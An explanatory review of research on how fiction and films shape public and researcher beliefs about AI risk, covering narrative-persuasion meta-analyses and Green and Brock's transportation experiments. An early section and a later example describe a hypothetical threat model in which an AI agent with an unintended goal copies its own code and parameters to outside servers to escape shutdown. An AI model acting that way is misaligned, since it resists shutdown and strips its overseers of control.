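# How fiction shapes researchers' and the public's beliefs about AI risk

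## What it means for a story to shape beliefs about AI risk

Storytellers wrote about artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone could build it. The word "robot" comes from a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Some of the plots are far older. In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on AI and robots in science fiction, Pintér (2026) sees the myth of Pandora's box in films in which a machine escapes its makers.

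Researchers now study some of these dangers as practical problems, and people in the field disagree about how the stories have affected it. Some complain that films distort the subject. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from new technology. She recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute first spoke about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". Others credit fiction with bringing them into the field. Both are causal claims, and the evidence for them varies widely in strength.

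### AI risk, alignment and threat models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. It sorts AI risks into malicious use, such as a criminal running a scam with AI-written messages; malfunctions; and systemic risks, which arise from how people and institutions change as they adopt AI. Arguments about fiction mostly concern a kind of malfunction called loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

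AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Failures can be undramatic. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but wasn't the one the researchers intended. This failure didn't require the agent to be conscious or to hate anyone.

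A threat model is an account of how AI could cause harm, including which system causes it, by what steps, and with what result. For example, a company gives an AI agent access to its cloud computing account. The agent has picked up a goal that its developers did not intend, and a shutdown would interfere with that goal. So it copies its own code and parameters to servers elsewhere, and the company can no longer switch it off. A sceptic can question whether the agent could do the copying, whether it would tend to, and whether anyone would give it that much access. There is much less to question in "the machines rise up", because it names a result and leaves out the steps.

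Psychologists also separate beliefs, which concern what is true, from attitudes, which concern what is good or bad. For example, someone might believe that an advanced AI would resist shutdown and hold the attitude that governments ought to ban such a system. When a story changes people's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behavior, the usual term is narrative persuasion.

### Entertainment, teaching and forecasting

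Texts about AI differ in what their makers want from the reader. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, pooled 77 randomised comparisons involving films, television and audio dramas. They call a story "entertainment-first" if its makers mainly wanted to entertain, and "education-first" if it was designed or commissioned to change its audience. *The Terminator* is entertainment-first. The radio dramas that promoted ethnic reconciliation in Rwanda were education-first, and so are the television scripts about fair uses of AI that compete for a prize the Future of Life Institute helps to run. Education-first stories also include fiction that teaches or recruits without an institution behind it, such as *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), the fan fiction in which the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky set out to teach a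 style of reasoning.

Scenarios can also read like stories, but they are meant as forecasts or illustrations. A scenario such as *AI 2027*, which a group of forecasters published in 2025, describes future events by date or step by step, and critics can check it against what happens.

Forecasters claim that events could go roughly as they describe, and can give reasons, while screenwriters choose events to serve the plot without making any such claim. Yudkowsky called the mistake of drawing conclusions about the world from such inventions "generalization from fictional evidence". He coined the term in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, an AI alignment wiki entry by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461.

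Stories made mainly to entertain may affect audiences about as much as stories made mainly to educate. Rahmani and colleagues measured an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations for entertainment-first stories and 0.23 for education-first ones (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread). The comparison is loose, because researchers tested the entertainment mostly in laboratories and the education mostly in the field, and on different subjects. Still, it gives no reason to assume that a film doesn't affect beliefs just because it wasn't made to persuade.

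### Four ways a story could matter

A story can give someone a new belief. For example, a person who has never wondered whether a machine would resist shutdown may watch a film in which one does, and leave thinking that a real one might.

A story can also make vivid a belief that the viewer already held, and an observer can easily mistake this for the story creating the belief. In a study reported in 2008, Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews in Britain about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often brought up science fiction, but Pintér reports that they frequently did so ironically or as a joke, and used it as shorthand for deep convictions they already held. Similarly, when someone mentions the Terminator in a conversation about AI, the film may not be the source of their worry.

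A film might instead change which dangers a viewer thinks about without changing how great the viewer thinks the danger is. Early research on media effects found this pattern. Isabella Hermann, a scholar of science fiction, argues that humanoid robots and self-aware machines draw attention away from government surveillance, biased software and the exploitation of workers. Experiments have hardly tested this claim. Only four of the studies that Rahmani and colleagues pooled measured how much priority people gave an issue. The average effect was 0.16 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero.

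A story could also influence people's careers. Alignment researchers are very few compared with the audience of a successful film, so a story that left the average reader unmoved could still matter a good deal to the field if it influenced a dozen people who went on to work in it. A study that averages over all readers would miss this effect.

### Why influence is hard to show

If people who watch many AI films fear AI more than other people do, the films may have frightened them. Or people who already felt uneasy about machines may have sought out films about dangerous ones. That would be a selection effect, a pattern caused by who watches the films rather than by what the films show. A third factor could also cause both the viewing and the fear. Laura Sartori and Giulia Bocca, who published a survey of Italians in 2023, found much more fear of AI among people born between 1997 and 2003.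 They attributed this partly to growing up with dystopian fiction such as *Black Mirror*. But that generation also differs from older ones in other ways, such as the jobs it is competing for, and a single questionnaire cannot separate the effect of the fiction from the effects of those other differences.

Writers also take ideas from AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute has sponsored projects that pair writers with technologists, and it was preparing maps of possible AI futures for artists to flesh out, as Scientific American reported. If a researcher and a screenwriter share a picture of runaway AI, the resemblance alone doesn't show who influenced whom. The screenwriter may have got it from researchers, or both may have taken it from the same old myths.

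The limits of memory make it harder still to tell whether a novel led someone into the field. Researchers who credit a novel often do so years later, knowing how their careers turned out, and people partly reconstruct such memories when they recount them. They easily recall a book that fits their later career, but may leave out the friend who gave it to them or the job that happened to be open.

Even an accurate memory of a book doesn't establish its counterfactual influence, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A teenager who already liked computers and philosophy might have met the same ideas in a lecture a year later. In that case the novel brought the career forward by a year, even if the person gives it a much larger role when telling the story.

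### What each kind of evidence can establish

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. Researchers randomly assign people to the story or to something else, so chance is the only other reason for the groups to differ. This provides the strongest evidence that a story changed a belief, but the result applies only to the people, the story and the delay before measurement that were tested. Volunteers who watch a film in a laboratory are not much like viewers at home. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations in laboratory experiments and 0.11 in field experiments, though the field estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Experiments are also poorly suited to studying how stories affect career choices, because researchers would have to assign novels to teenagers and follow them for twenty years.

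Showing that a story changed beliefs requires a comparison, which some studies that sound like experiments lack. Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini had 128 engineering students watch films and read an article about humans and robots, then asked for their views. Afterwards, nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. Pintér points out that the study doesn't indicate what the students thought beforehand, or whether the science fiction fans among them differed from the rest. Without such comparisons, the figure can't show how the films affected the students' views.

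A survey correlation is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. It can show that watching fiction about AI and fearing AI go together, and it can show this in a nationally representative sample, which few experiments have. Personal accounts are the weakest evidence of cause, though they include details that a questionnaire would miss. They can establish that someone read a book, roughly when, and what effect that person believes it had. They may be the only evidence of how fiction influenced careers, and a letter or diary from the time is better evidence than an interview decades later.

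Pintér reviewed English-language work up to 2025 and found few experiments on whether fiction about AI changes attitudes, and no studies that tracked its effects over the long term. The best measurements of narrative persuasion therefore come from stories about other subjects, mainly health and prejudice.

### How to read an effect size

Experimenters use different questionnaires, so they convert their results to common units. The commonest is *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups in standard deviations:

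*d* = (average of story group − average of comparison group) / standard deviation

A *d* of 0.5 means the groups' averages differ by half a standard deviation. The correlation *r* ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities are related. In an experiment, one of the quantities can be whether a person got the story (1) or not (0).

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies of one question and gives more weight to the more precise studies. Rahmani and colleagues pooled all their findings with a method that gives a result four times the weight of one with twice its standard error. If journals publish striking results and reject dull ones, the pooled average will be too high. A common sign of this is that small studies report larger effects than big ones. Rahmani and colleagues looked for that pattern and did not find it.

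The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested calling a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, Lakens (2013) considers these labels arbitrary and notes that an intervention which reliably cut suicide rates would matter even at a *d* of 0.1.

*d* is easier to picture as the chance that a random person from the story group scores higher than a random person from the other group. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the two people averages *d*. The gap has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two scores add up. The chance that the gap is above zero is then Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a value. This is the "common language effect size" in *Not normal*, a 2026 simulation study of such measures. With no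 effect, the chance is 50%. For comparison, a random young man in the United States is taller than a random young woman 92% of the time, according to *CL*, a handout from East Carolina University.

Two results from research on stories show the arithmetic. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, pooled 37 studies with 7,376 people and found a correlation of *r* = .17 between getting a story and holding the beliefs it favours. For groups of equal size, the conversion in *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d* is

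*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.34 / 0.985 ≈ 0.35

Dividing by √2 gives about 0.24, and 60% of a bell curve lies below that value. So a random reader of the story scores higher than a random non-reader about 60% of the time.

Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, found a *d* of 0.14 immediately after exposure, across 14 studies. The same steps give Φ(0.10), or about 54%. However, their comparison group is different because it also received a persuasive message, one that used reasons and evidence instead of a story. The 54% therefore measures what the story form adds.

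| Outcome | Story compared with | Source | *d* | Chance that the story group's member scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | No story | Braddock and Dillard | 0.35 | 60% |
| Beliefs | No message or an unrelated one | Rahmani and colleagues | 0.32 | 59% |
| All outcomes, field experiments | No message or an unrelated one | Rahmani and colleagues | 0.11 | 53% |
| All outcomes | A non-story message | Oschatz and Marker | 0.14 | 54% |
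| Beliefs | A non-story message | Oschatz and Marker | 0.02 | 51% |

The last row is based on only five studies, and its margin of error ranges from a small advantage for the plain message to a small advantage for the story. On current evidence, someone who learns about a danger from a story may well end up with much the same beliefs as someone who reads an ordinary leaflet arguing that the danger is real.

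## How a story changes what readers believe about the real world

Stories can change beliefs about the real world even though they rarely argue for them. A film can leave viewers with a belief about real computers that nobody in it states, whereas a leaflet about a danger makes claims and gives reasons that a reader can check for weaknesses. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed transportation theory to explain this and tested it in four experiments that much later research builds on.

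### How absorption could change a belief

Transportation is absorption in a story, and it combines attention, emotion and mental imagery. Green and Brock took the idea from the psychologist Richard Gerrig. In 1993, he compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with part of it, and comes back a little changed.

According to the theory, the reader first pays attention to the story, pictures its scenes and starts to care about its characters. Facts that contradict the story then come to mind less easily. The theory also draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's claim that people believe what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it. An absorbed reader is less able to make that effort, and less willing to, because stopping to check a detail would spoil the story. The reader therefore raises fewer objections, and ideas from the story can become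 beliefs about the real world.

Many of these ideas are implicit. If a character in a story commits a murder while on a day pass from a psychiatric hospital, readers may infer that day passes are dangerous. The author never states this, so readers have no claim to dispute.

Green and Brock suggest two other ways a story may change beliefs. A vivid story may work somewhat like personal experience, which can shape attitudes strongly. Readers who like a character may also adopt the character's opinions, much as they would a friend's.

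Some of this account now looks too simple. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, describe attention as rising and falling during a story and peaking at suspenseful moments. They also report a 2023 study by Tchernev and colleagues in which the most absorbed people thought more about themselves and the real world. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that absorbed readers lose touch with real-world facts. Green and Appel think that personal memories that fit a story reinforce its message, while memories that contradict it can break the absorption.

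Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann (2009) dispute Gilbert's claim in *You don't have to believe*. They point out that most of the evidence for it comes from experiments with invented facts, for example about an imaginary animal called a "glark", which participants couldn't check against anything they knew. They argue that people with relevant knowledge can reject a false claim quickly and with little effort. If so, a programmer will easily spot a film's mistakes about present-day software, but few viewers know anything that would help them judge how a machine much smarter than people would behave.

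### Measuring absorption

Green and Brock measure transportation with a 15-item questionnaire. Readers rate each item on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Eleven items apply to any story, and the other four are about images from the particular story. Total scores range from 15 to 105.

| What the item covers | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Attention | "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" |
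| Attention (scored in reverse) | "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative" |
| Suspense | "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended" |
| Emotion | "The narrative affected me emotionally" |
| Imagery | "While reading the narrative I had a vivid image of Katie" |
| Lasting impression | "The events in the narrative have changed my life" |

Green and Brock's first three experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a story featuring a little girl named Katie. To check that their absorption scale responds to the story, they wrote a dull version in which a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle and nobody dies. Among 38 students, the original averaged 74 on the scale and the dull version 62. Scores had almost no relation to how much a student enjoys thinking (*r* = .09), which fits the theory's claim that absorption is different from weighing arguments.

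In the last item in the table, though, readers report whether the story changed them, which is close to what the scale is supposed to predict. This overlap inflates the correlation between absorption and belief, but only a little, because it affects just one item in 15.

### Three experiments with "Murder at the Mall"

In Experiment 1, 97 students at Ohio State University read the nine-page story, which Green and Brock adapted from Sherwin Nuland's nonfiction bestseller *How We Die*. In the story, a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death while she is at a shopping mall with her older sister. Some students read it in newspaper columns, with a note that the events had really happened. Others read it laid out as in a literary magazine, with a note that it was fiction.

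The students then answered questions about the real world: how often someone dies in a stabbing in the United States, or at a mall in Ohio; whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out without supervision; whether people get what they deserve; and whether crime pays. Nuland's text was about how bodies die and didn't argue for an answer to any of these questions.

Green and Brock divided the students at the median transportation score. The more absorbed half gave higher estimates of violence. They were also more in favor of restricting psychiatric patients, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The two halves didn't differ reliably in their beliefs about justice or whether crime pays.

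In Experiment 2, Green and Brock tried to change how absorbed people were in the story. They told some of the 69 students to imagine themselves as Katie's sister, as an actor would, others simply to pay attention, and a third group to look for words too hard for a fourth-grade reader. Average transportation scores in the three groups were 74, 71 and 65, a difference that could be due to chance, and the instructions had no reliable effect on beliefs. Several students in the third group said they had tried to look for hard words but got caught up in the story.

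The same experiment tested scepticism by asking students to go back through the text and circle "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed half circled 4.1 on average, compared with 10.5 for the less absorbed half.

Experiment 3 repeated the acting and attention instructions with 274 students, and the instructions again made no difference to absorption. But in this larger sample, the more absorbed half differed reliably from the other half in their beliefs about violence, justice and whether crime pays. The table shows the gap between the two halves in each experiment, in standard deviations, calculated from Green and Brock's reported averages.

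| Belief | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence is common | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Psychiatric patients need restrictions | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| The world is unjust | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Crime doesn't pay | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

All twelve gaps point in the predicted direction, which would be unlikely if absorption and belief were unrelated. Most are modest, and the one large gap comes from the smallest experiment.

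The last two rows are also harder to interpret than the first two. Green and Brock counted readers as agreeing with the story if they thought the world less just, and also if they thought that crime doesn't pay, because the killer in the story gained nothing. But someone could as easily argue that a child's senseless death should weaken the belief that crime doesn't pay. In a pretest, 49 readers rated how persuasive the story was about each statement from 1 to 7, and they put both of these topics below 3.

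### Correlation and noisy questions

These gaps don't show that absorption changed anyone's beliefs, because students were not randomly assigned to be more or less absorbed. People who already feared violence may have found the murder more gripping. In Experiment 1, students also answered the belief questions before they rated their absorption, so their belief answers could have influenced their ratings.

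Green and Brock tested whether prior beliefs affect absorption with another 50 students, whose beliefs they had measured five to nine weeks before the reading. Those earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became, but absorption predicted how much their beliefs about psychiatric patients and justice changed. This makes it less likely that the beliefs caused the absorption, but it doesn't rule out a third factor, such as careful reading, which might make a student both more absorbed and more likely to pick up what the story implies.

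The belief measures were poor too. Each of the first three rows in the table combines two questions that are meant to measure one belief. Researchers check such combinations with Cronbach's alpha, which is near 1 when the questions rise and fall together and near 0 when they are unrelated. Alpha was .69 for psychiatric patients but only .47 for violence and .28 for justice. For two questions with similar spread, alpha depends on the correlation *r* between them:

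alpha = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

An alpha of .28 therefore means a correlation of about .16. In Green and Brock's data, whether a student thought that good people often suffer only weakly predicted whether the same student thought people get what they deserve.

Noise of this kind usually hides a relationship instead of creating one, so the true link between absorption and belief may be stronger than it appears in the table. It is also unclear which belief was linked to absorption, and this is the harder problem, because a shift on two barely related questions is weak evidence that readers changed their minds about justice in general.

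### An experiment that did change absorption

Experiment 4 dealt with several of these problems. Green and Brock chose a less gripping story, "Two Were Left", in which a boy and his dog are starving on an iceberg. Each could kill the other for food, but neither does, and a pilot rescues them. The belief questions were about loyalty and friendship, such as whether a starving person might betray friends for food.

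This time, 165 students read the story, "Two Were Left", and for comparison 36 read an unrelated one and 99 read nothing. These group sizes, taken from the paper, add up to 300, but Green and Brock give the total as 258. On a seven-point scale, readers of "Two Were Left" averaged 4.75 for beliefs that fit the story, against 4.50 for the other groups. This difference of about 0.42 standard deviations is the only direct evidence in the four experiments that a story changed readers' beliefs.

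Students told to look for hard words were less absorbed in the story than students who read normally, scoring 59 for transportation against 64. Their beliefs were also less in line with the story, at 4.65 against 4.86. Because the experimenters gave the instructions, the students' own tastes can't explain these differences.

Readers looking for hard words may simply have taken in less of the plot, so it is less certain what the instructions changed. These readers got slightly more recall questions wrong and mentioned fewer story events when they listed their thoughts. The difference in beliefs remained significant when Green and Brock adjusted for the thought lists, but not when they adjusted for the recall test (*p* = .10). The experiment therefore shows that a story influences distracted readers' beliefs less, and it gives some support to the idea that reduced absorption is the reason.

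### False facts that readers learn from fiction

Loyalty is a matter of values, so nobody can say what the correct score on it is. Other researchers have used claims that are plainly false. In *The Representation of Fictional Information*, Gerrig and Prentice (1991) had students read short stories whose characters talked about real-world topics and sometimes made false claims, such as that mental illness is contagious. When a story had contained the false version of a claim, readers later took longer to judge whether the claim was true in the real world.

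A second experiment suggested that readers also keep some fictional information separate from what they know about the world. Gerrig and Prentice concluded that people store fictional information in a mixed form. Green and Brock, summarizing this work, stress that readers absorbed general claims that didn't depend on the story's setting. By that logic, someone who watches *The Terminator* won't come to believe that its military computer Skynet exists, but might absorb the general idea that a computer would fight back against people who tried to turn it off.

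In 1997 Prentice, Gerrig and Daniel Bailis tested whether readers are more careful when they know a story's setting. Students read stories set either at their own university or at another one. They came to accept weak and even blatantly false claims, such as that aerobic exercise weakens the heart and lungs, but only when the story was set at the other university. Wheeler, Green and Brock repeated the experiment three times in 1999. Students again accepted the false claims, but the setting made no difference. There is therefore good evidence that readers accept false claims from stories, but only poor evidence that a familiar setting protects them.

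Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, tested knowledge rather than agreement. Participants read short stories containing information about the real world and, after a short delay, took a general knowledge test. They used information from the stories to answer the questions, even when it contradicted fairly well-known facts.

Warning readers that a story may contain errors doesn't seem to stop them from learning those errors. In *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006), students who were warned relied on the errors just as much as students who weren't. Using stories at a sixth-grade reading level didn't help either, though it should have left university students with attention to spare for catching mistakes. Readers learned fewer errors only when they had to check for them while reading, and they still learned some.

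Easier stories did not help readers reject false claims. This seems to count against transportation theory's explanation that readers believe such claims because the story uses up the mental effort that disbelief requires. It seems more likely that people don't think to check a story unless something prompts them.

### What a fiction label changes

Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fiction had no reliable effect on readers' absorption or beliefs across the full sample in any of their four experiments. In Experiment 3, they even told some students that the murder in the story was a doctor's dream, as recorded in the proceedings of a conference on dreams. These results weaken the natural defence of films about AI that everyone knows they are fiction.

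One reason might be that the students didn't take in the labels. In each of the first three experiments, about a third of them couldn't correctly say afterwards whether the text was fact or fiction, although the label was in bold and, in two experiments, appeared on every page. The most common mistake was to remember fiction as true. Green and Brock suggest that vivid details in a story feel like the details of a real memory, so readers later take the events for real. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that people must have ways to tell fact from fiction besides keeping track of where a memory came from.

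When Green and Brock looked only at students who remembered the label, the results were less consistent. In Experiment 2, those who knew they had read a news report were more in favour of restricting psychiatric patients than those who knew they had read fiction. Experiment 3 showed a similar but weaker pattern, but in Experiment 1, readers of fiction gave higher estimates of violence. People who remember a label may differ from people who forget it, so random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable.

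In Experiment 4, students had to circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before reading, and nearly all remembered the answer. The label still made no detectable difference to beliefs. But with only about 80 readers per label, the experiment would probably have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is about the average effect of a whole film in the meta-analysis by Rahmani and colleagues. In a separate 1999 experiment by Jeffrey Strange and Cynthia Leung, a story about school dropouts was equally persuasive as news and as fiction. Braddock and Dillard compared factual with fictional stories across studies and found mixed results.

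Labeling a story as fiction seems to do little to stop it from changing readers' beliefs, at least for stories like these. "Murder at the Mall" describes real events, and readers know that stabbings occur even when the story is labeled fiction. A film about a superintelligent machine, however, depends on technology that viewers may consider impossible. None of these experiments tested whether people discount a story more when its central premise is invented.

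### What the pooled studies measured

Many researchers later used Green and Brock's scale or one like it. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014), the first meta-analysis of this work, covered 132 effects from 76 articles. More absorbed people held beliefs closer to the story (a correlation of .26), and the link was stronger for intentions (.31) and attitudes (.44). They also had fewer critical thoughts (−.20). People were more absorbed when the plot was easy to picture (.29), the story seemed true to life (.27) and the topic was familiar (.21).

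Van Laer and colleagues adjusted these correlations upwards to allow for noisy questionnaires. They divided each one by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities:

adjusted correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Green and Brock's transportation scale had a reliability of .76, and their violence questions had a reliability of .47. Correcting for measurement error at those reliabilities would raise an observed correlation of .20 to about .33, which is an estimate of what researchers would have found with perfectly reliable questionnaires.

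More importantly, these correlations compare people who all received a story. Suppose a film about AI absorbs half its audience and makes them more worried, while the other half find it silly and become less worried by the same amount. Average worry wouldn't change, but absorption and worry would be strongly correlated. A correlation of .26 between absorption and belief therefore doesn't measure how much stories change beliefs.

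Braddock and Dillard pooled studies that compared people who got a story with people who didn't, and found a correlation of .17 between getting a story and holding beliefs that matched it. The correlations for attitudes (.19) and intentions (.17) were similar. The correlation for behavior was .23, but it came from only five studies. Effects were about the same size for text, audio and video. They varied between studies for reasons that Braddock and Dillard couldn't identify, so the average is a poor guide to what any single novel or film will do.

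The changes also tend to be narrow. Rahmani and colleagues found few experiments in which a story broadly altered people's values. Usually people changed their minds about the particular issue in the plot. If this pattern holds, a film about a rogue military computer would be more likely to change views on military computers than on technology in general.

Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, reviewed 30 systematic reviews and found that stories had a persuasive advantage overall. The advantage was clear against most kinds of comparison but mixed against statistics. Reviews of one subject often include many of the same studies, so these 30 reviews are much weaker evidence than 30 independent confirmations would be.

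### Why the comparison matters

Part of a story's effect on beliefs comes from the information in it, so comparing a story with no message doesn't show how much the story form adds. In the experiments Rahmani and colleagues reviewed, stories changed beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations more than no message or an unrelated one, but by only 0.01 more than non-story messages with the same content.

These figures suggest that nearly all of the effect on beliefs comes from the information, but the second is based on few studies and has a margin of error from −0.32 to 0.34. The upper end of that range is as large as the whole effect of a story compared with no message. For attitudes, the estimated advantage of stories was larger, at 0.44, but the margin of error was so wide that we can conclude almost nothing from it.

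Stories and statistics differ in content as well as form. A story about one patient who suffers a side effect shows that the side effect can happen. A table covering ten thousand patients also shows how often it happens, which ought to matter more to a reader estimating the risk. This fits a meta-analysis of health messages, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude, and intention* (Zebregs and colleagues, 2015), which found that statistics had a larger effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had a larger effect on intentions.

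Research on environmental messages has produced somewhat different results. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories increased both people's sense of risk and their intention to act, and that video strengthened the effect on their sense of risk. That sense may be partly a feeling and not only an estimate of probability, which would help explain why stories affect it.

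Whether stories persuade people more than statistics also depends on the subject. *When poignant stories outweigh cold* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 61 papers, found that anecdotes were more persuasive when emotions ran high, for example when a threat was severe, concerned health or affected the reader personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was milder or fell on other people. Some of the possible harms from AI are extremely severe, but they aren't mainly about health, and many people may think of them as someone else's problem. These findings therefore don't clearly predict whether stories or statistics would persuade people more about AI risk.

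Which comparison to use depends on the question. Most people who saw *The Terminator* would otherwise have watched another film, not read a report on AI, so a study of its effect on public opinion should compare it with no message or an unrelated one. An alignment researcher deciding whether to write a short story or an essay needs to know how a story compares with a plain argument, and that comparison has the least evidence.

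Even that comparison leaves out how many people would read each version. Rahmani and colleagues note that participants in several experiments enjoyed stories more than plain messages with the same content. But none of the experiments that compared the two let people choose whether to watch. If far more people choose the story, it could change more minds in total even though it is no more persuasive to each reader.

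## Whether stories weaken resistance to counterargument

A story that persuades the average person no better than a plain argument could still work on people who reject plain arguments. Some psychologists expect this because they think stories lower people's guard. Their idea combines three claims:

- People think of fewer objections while they are absorbed in a story.
- They feel less pressure to change their minds.
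- The belief they take from the story survives an opposing argument that they hear later.

A man who considers AI risk nonsense might watch a film in which a machine copies itself to other servers to escape a shutdown. He might raise no objections while watching, not feel lectured, and leave slightly worried. If an engineer explained to him a week later why no company would give a machine that much access, his worry might go away. Most experiments wouldn't detect this change because they end before participants hear the other side.

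### Why a story might lower resistance

Psychologists call thinking of objections to a message "counterarguing". In *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, Slater and Rouner (2002) argued that people counterargue less when a story absorbs them and they identify with its characters (see events from a character's point of view). Sonya Dal Cin, Mark Zanna and Geoffrey Fong developed the argument in 2004, as did Emily Moyer-Gusé in 2008.

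Part of the explanation is that a story can hide its persuasive aim. People watch films for enjoyment, so they don't prepare to resist persuasion, and suspense can hide the message until late in the plot. Dal Cin and her colleagues give the example of an opponent of abortion, who would avoid a film about *Roe v. Wade* but might watch a film on another subject with a pro-choice subplot. Stories also tend to leave their claims unstated, as "Murder at the Mall" did.

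According to transportation theory, people absorbed in a story may also have too little attention left to object to its claims. Attachment to characters could matter too, because a character's experience is harder for viewers to dispute than a statistic.

If stories weaken resistance by hiding their persuasive aim, they should lose their advantage once people notice that aim. If they weaken it by occupying people's attention, they should interfere with all careful thinking, including thoughts that would have supported the message.

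Dal Cin and her colleagues expected stories to be especially good at changing strongly held attitudes, but their experiment can't show whether stories do this better than plain arguments, because it gave students only stories. The students watched or read four, including a shortened version of *Norma Rae*, a film about a woman who organises a union in a textile mill. Students who were more absorbed in a story agreed more with its message, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes they had measured weeks earlier.

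### How much less people object

*Overcoming resistance through narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun, 2020) pooled 15 results from nine experiments that compared stories with plain messages. People who got the story showed less resistance, by 0.21 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the story group would therefore resist less than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time (using the same calculation as for beliefs earlier).

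That average covers resistance in general. For counterarguing, *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe, 2021) cites a correlation of −.13 from the same meta-analysis, or a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations, and notes that results varied substantially between studies. Nine experiments are also few to support a claim that appears so often in advice to campaigners.

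Ratcliff and Sun also pooled 63 results from 25 studies of how engagement with a story relates to resistance. People who were more engaged tended to resist less, with a correlation of −.131. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because resistance could also reduce engagement. For example, someone who keeps finding fault with a film will have trouble getting absorbed in it.

### Why questionnaires are a weak test

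Researchers usually measure counterarguing by asking people about it afterwards. In *Competing with big business*, Scully, Brennan and colleagues (2017) asked people who had heard a radio interview to rate four statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Two statements described objecting to the interview, including "I found myself disagreeing with the interviewee/s' points". The other two described agreeing with the interviewees and accepting their arguments, so the researchers scored them in reverse.

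Half of this scale therefore measures whether the message persuaded people, which is what counterarguing is supposed to explain. Xu and colleagues also used a four-question scale, and their data show how closely the two can overlap. In their three samples, counterarguing had correlations of −.66, −.88 and −.72 with support for the policies in the message. The −.88 came from a sample of state legislators. Adjusting it for noisy questionnaires, with the formula van Laer and colleagues used, gives

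−.88 / √(.93 × .95) ≈ −.94

The correlation is so strong that the two questionnaires rank people in nearly the same order, so saying that a story reduced the legislators' counterarguing would be almost the same as saying that it won their support.

Self-reports have other problems. A person who dislikes a policy may report thinking of many arguments against it without having thought of any. A low score is also ambiguous, since the person may have found the message convincing, stopped listening, or found few claims to dispute.

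Green and Brock's task of circling false notes is more demanding because readers have to point to the flaw. But readers did this on a second reading, so the task measures which flaws they could find when asked, and they may not have noticed those flaws the first time.

### Strong facts and weak facts

Experimenters can test whether stories weaken resistance without asking people about their objections, by varying the strength of the facts. *Strategic Storytelling* (Krause and Rucker, 2019) did this in three experiments. If a story only distracts people from a message's weak points, it should make weak facts more persuasive without making strong facts less so. If it makes people think less about all the facts, it should also make strong facts less persuasive, because readers would no longer notice how good they are.

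*Facts and stories* (2019), a summary on the science news site Phys.org, describes the first experiment, in which 397 American adults read about an invented phone called Moonstone. Some read strong facts, such as that the phone could survive a fall of up to 30 feet. Others read weak ones, such as that it could survive a fall of up to 3 feet. Half of the participants read the facts in a plain list, and the other half read a story that contained the same facts.

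The story made the weak facts more persuasive and the strong facts less persuasive. A repeat with 389 adults gave similar results. In the third experiment, 293 people read about an invented flu medicine, and the researchers asked them whether they would give their email address to learn more. Of those who read strong facts alone, 34% agreed, compared with 18% of those who read the same facts in a story.

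That is a large drop in actual behavior, but the estimate is rough. If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error means the 16-point gap could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 30 points.

These results fit the busy-mind explanation better than the idea that stories only suppress objections. But the phone result may have another cause. It is hard to believe that a phone could survive a 30-foot fall, and readers of a story may assume the author made it up. Either way, a writer who scatters good evidence about AI risk through a novel could make it less persuasive.

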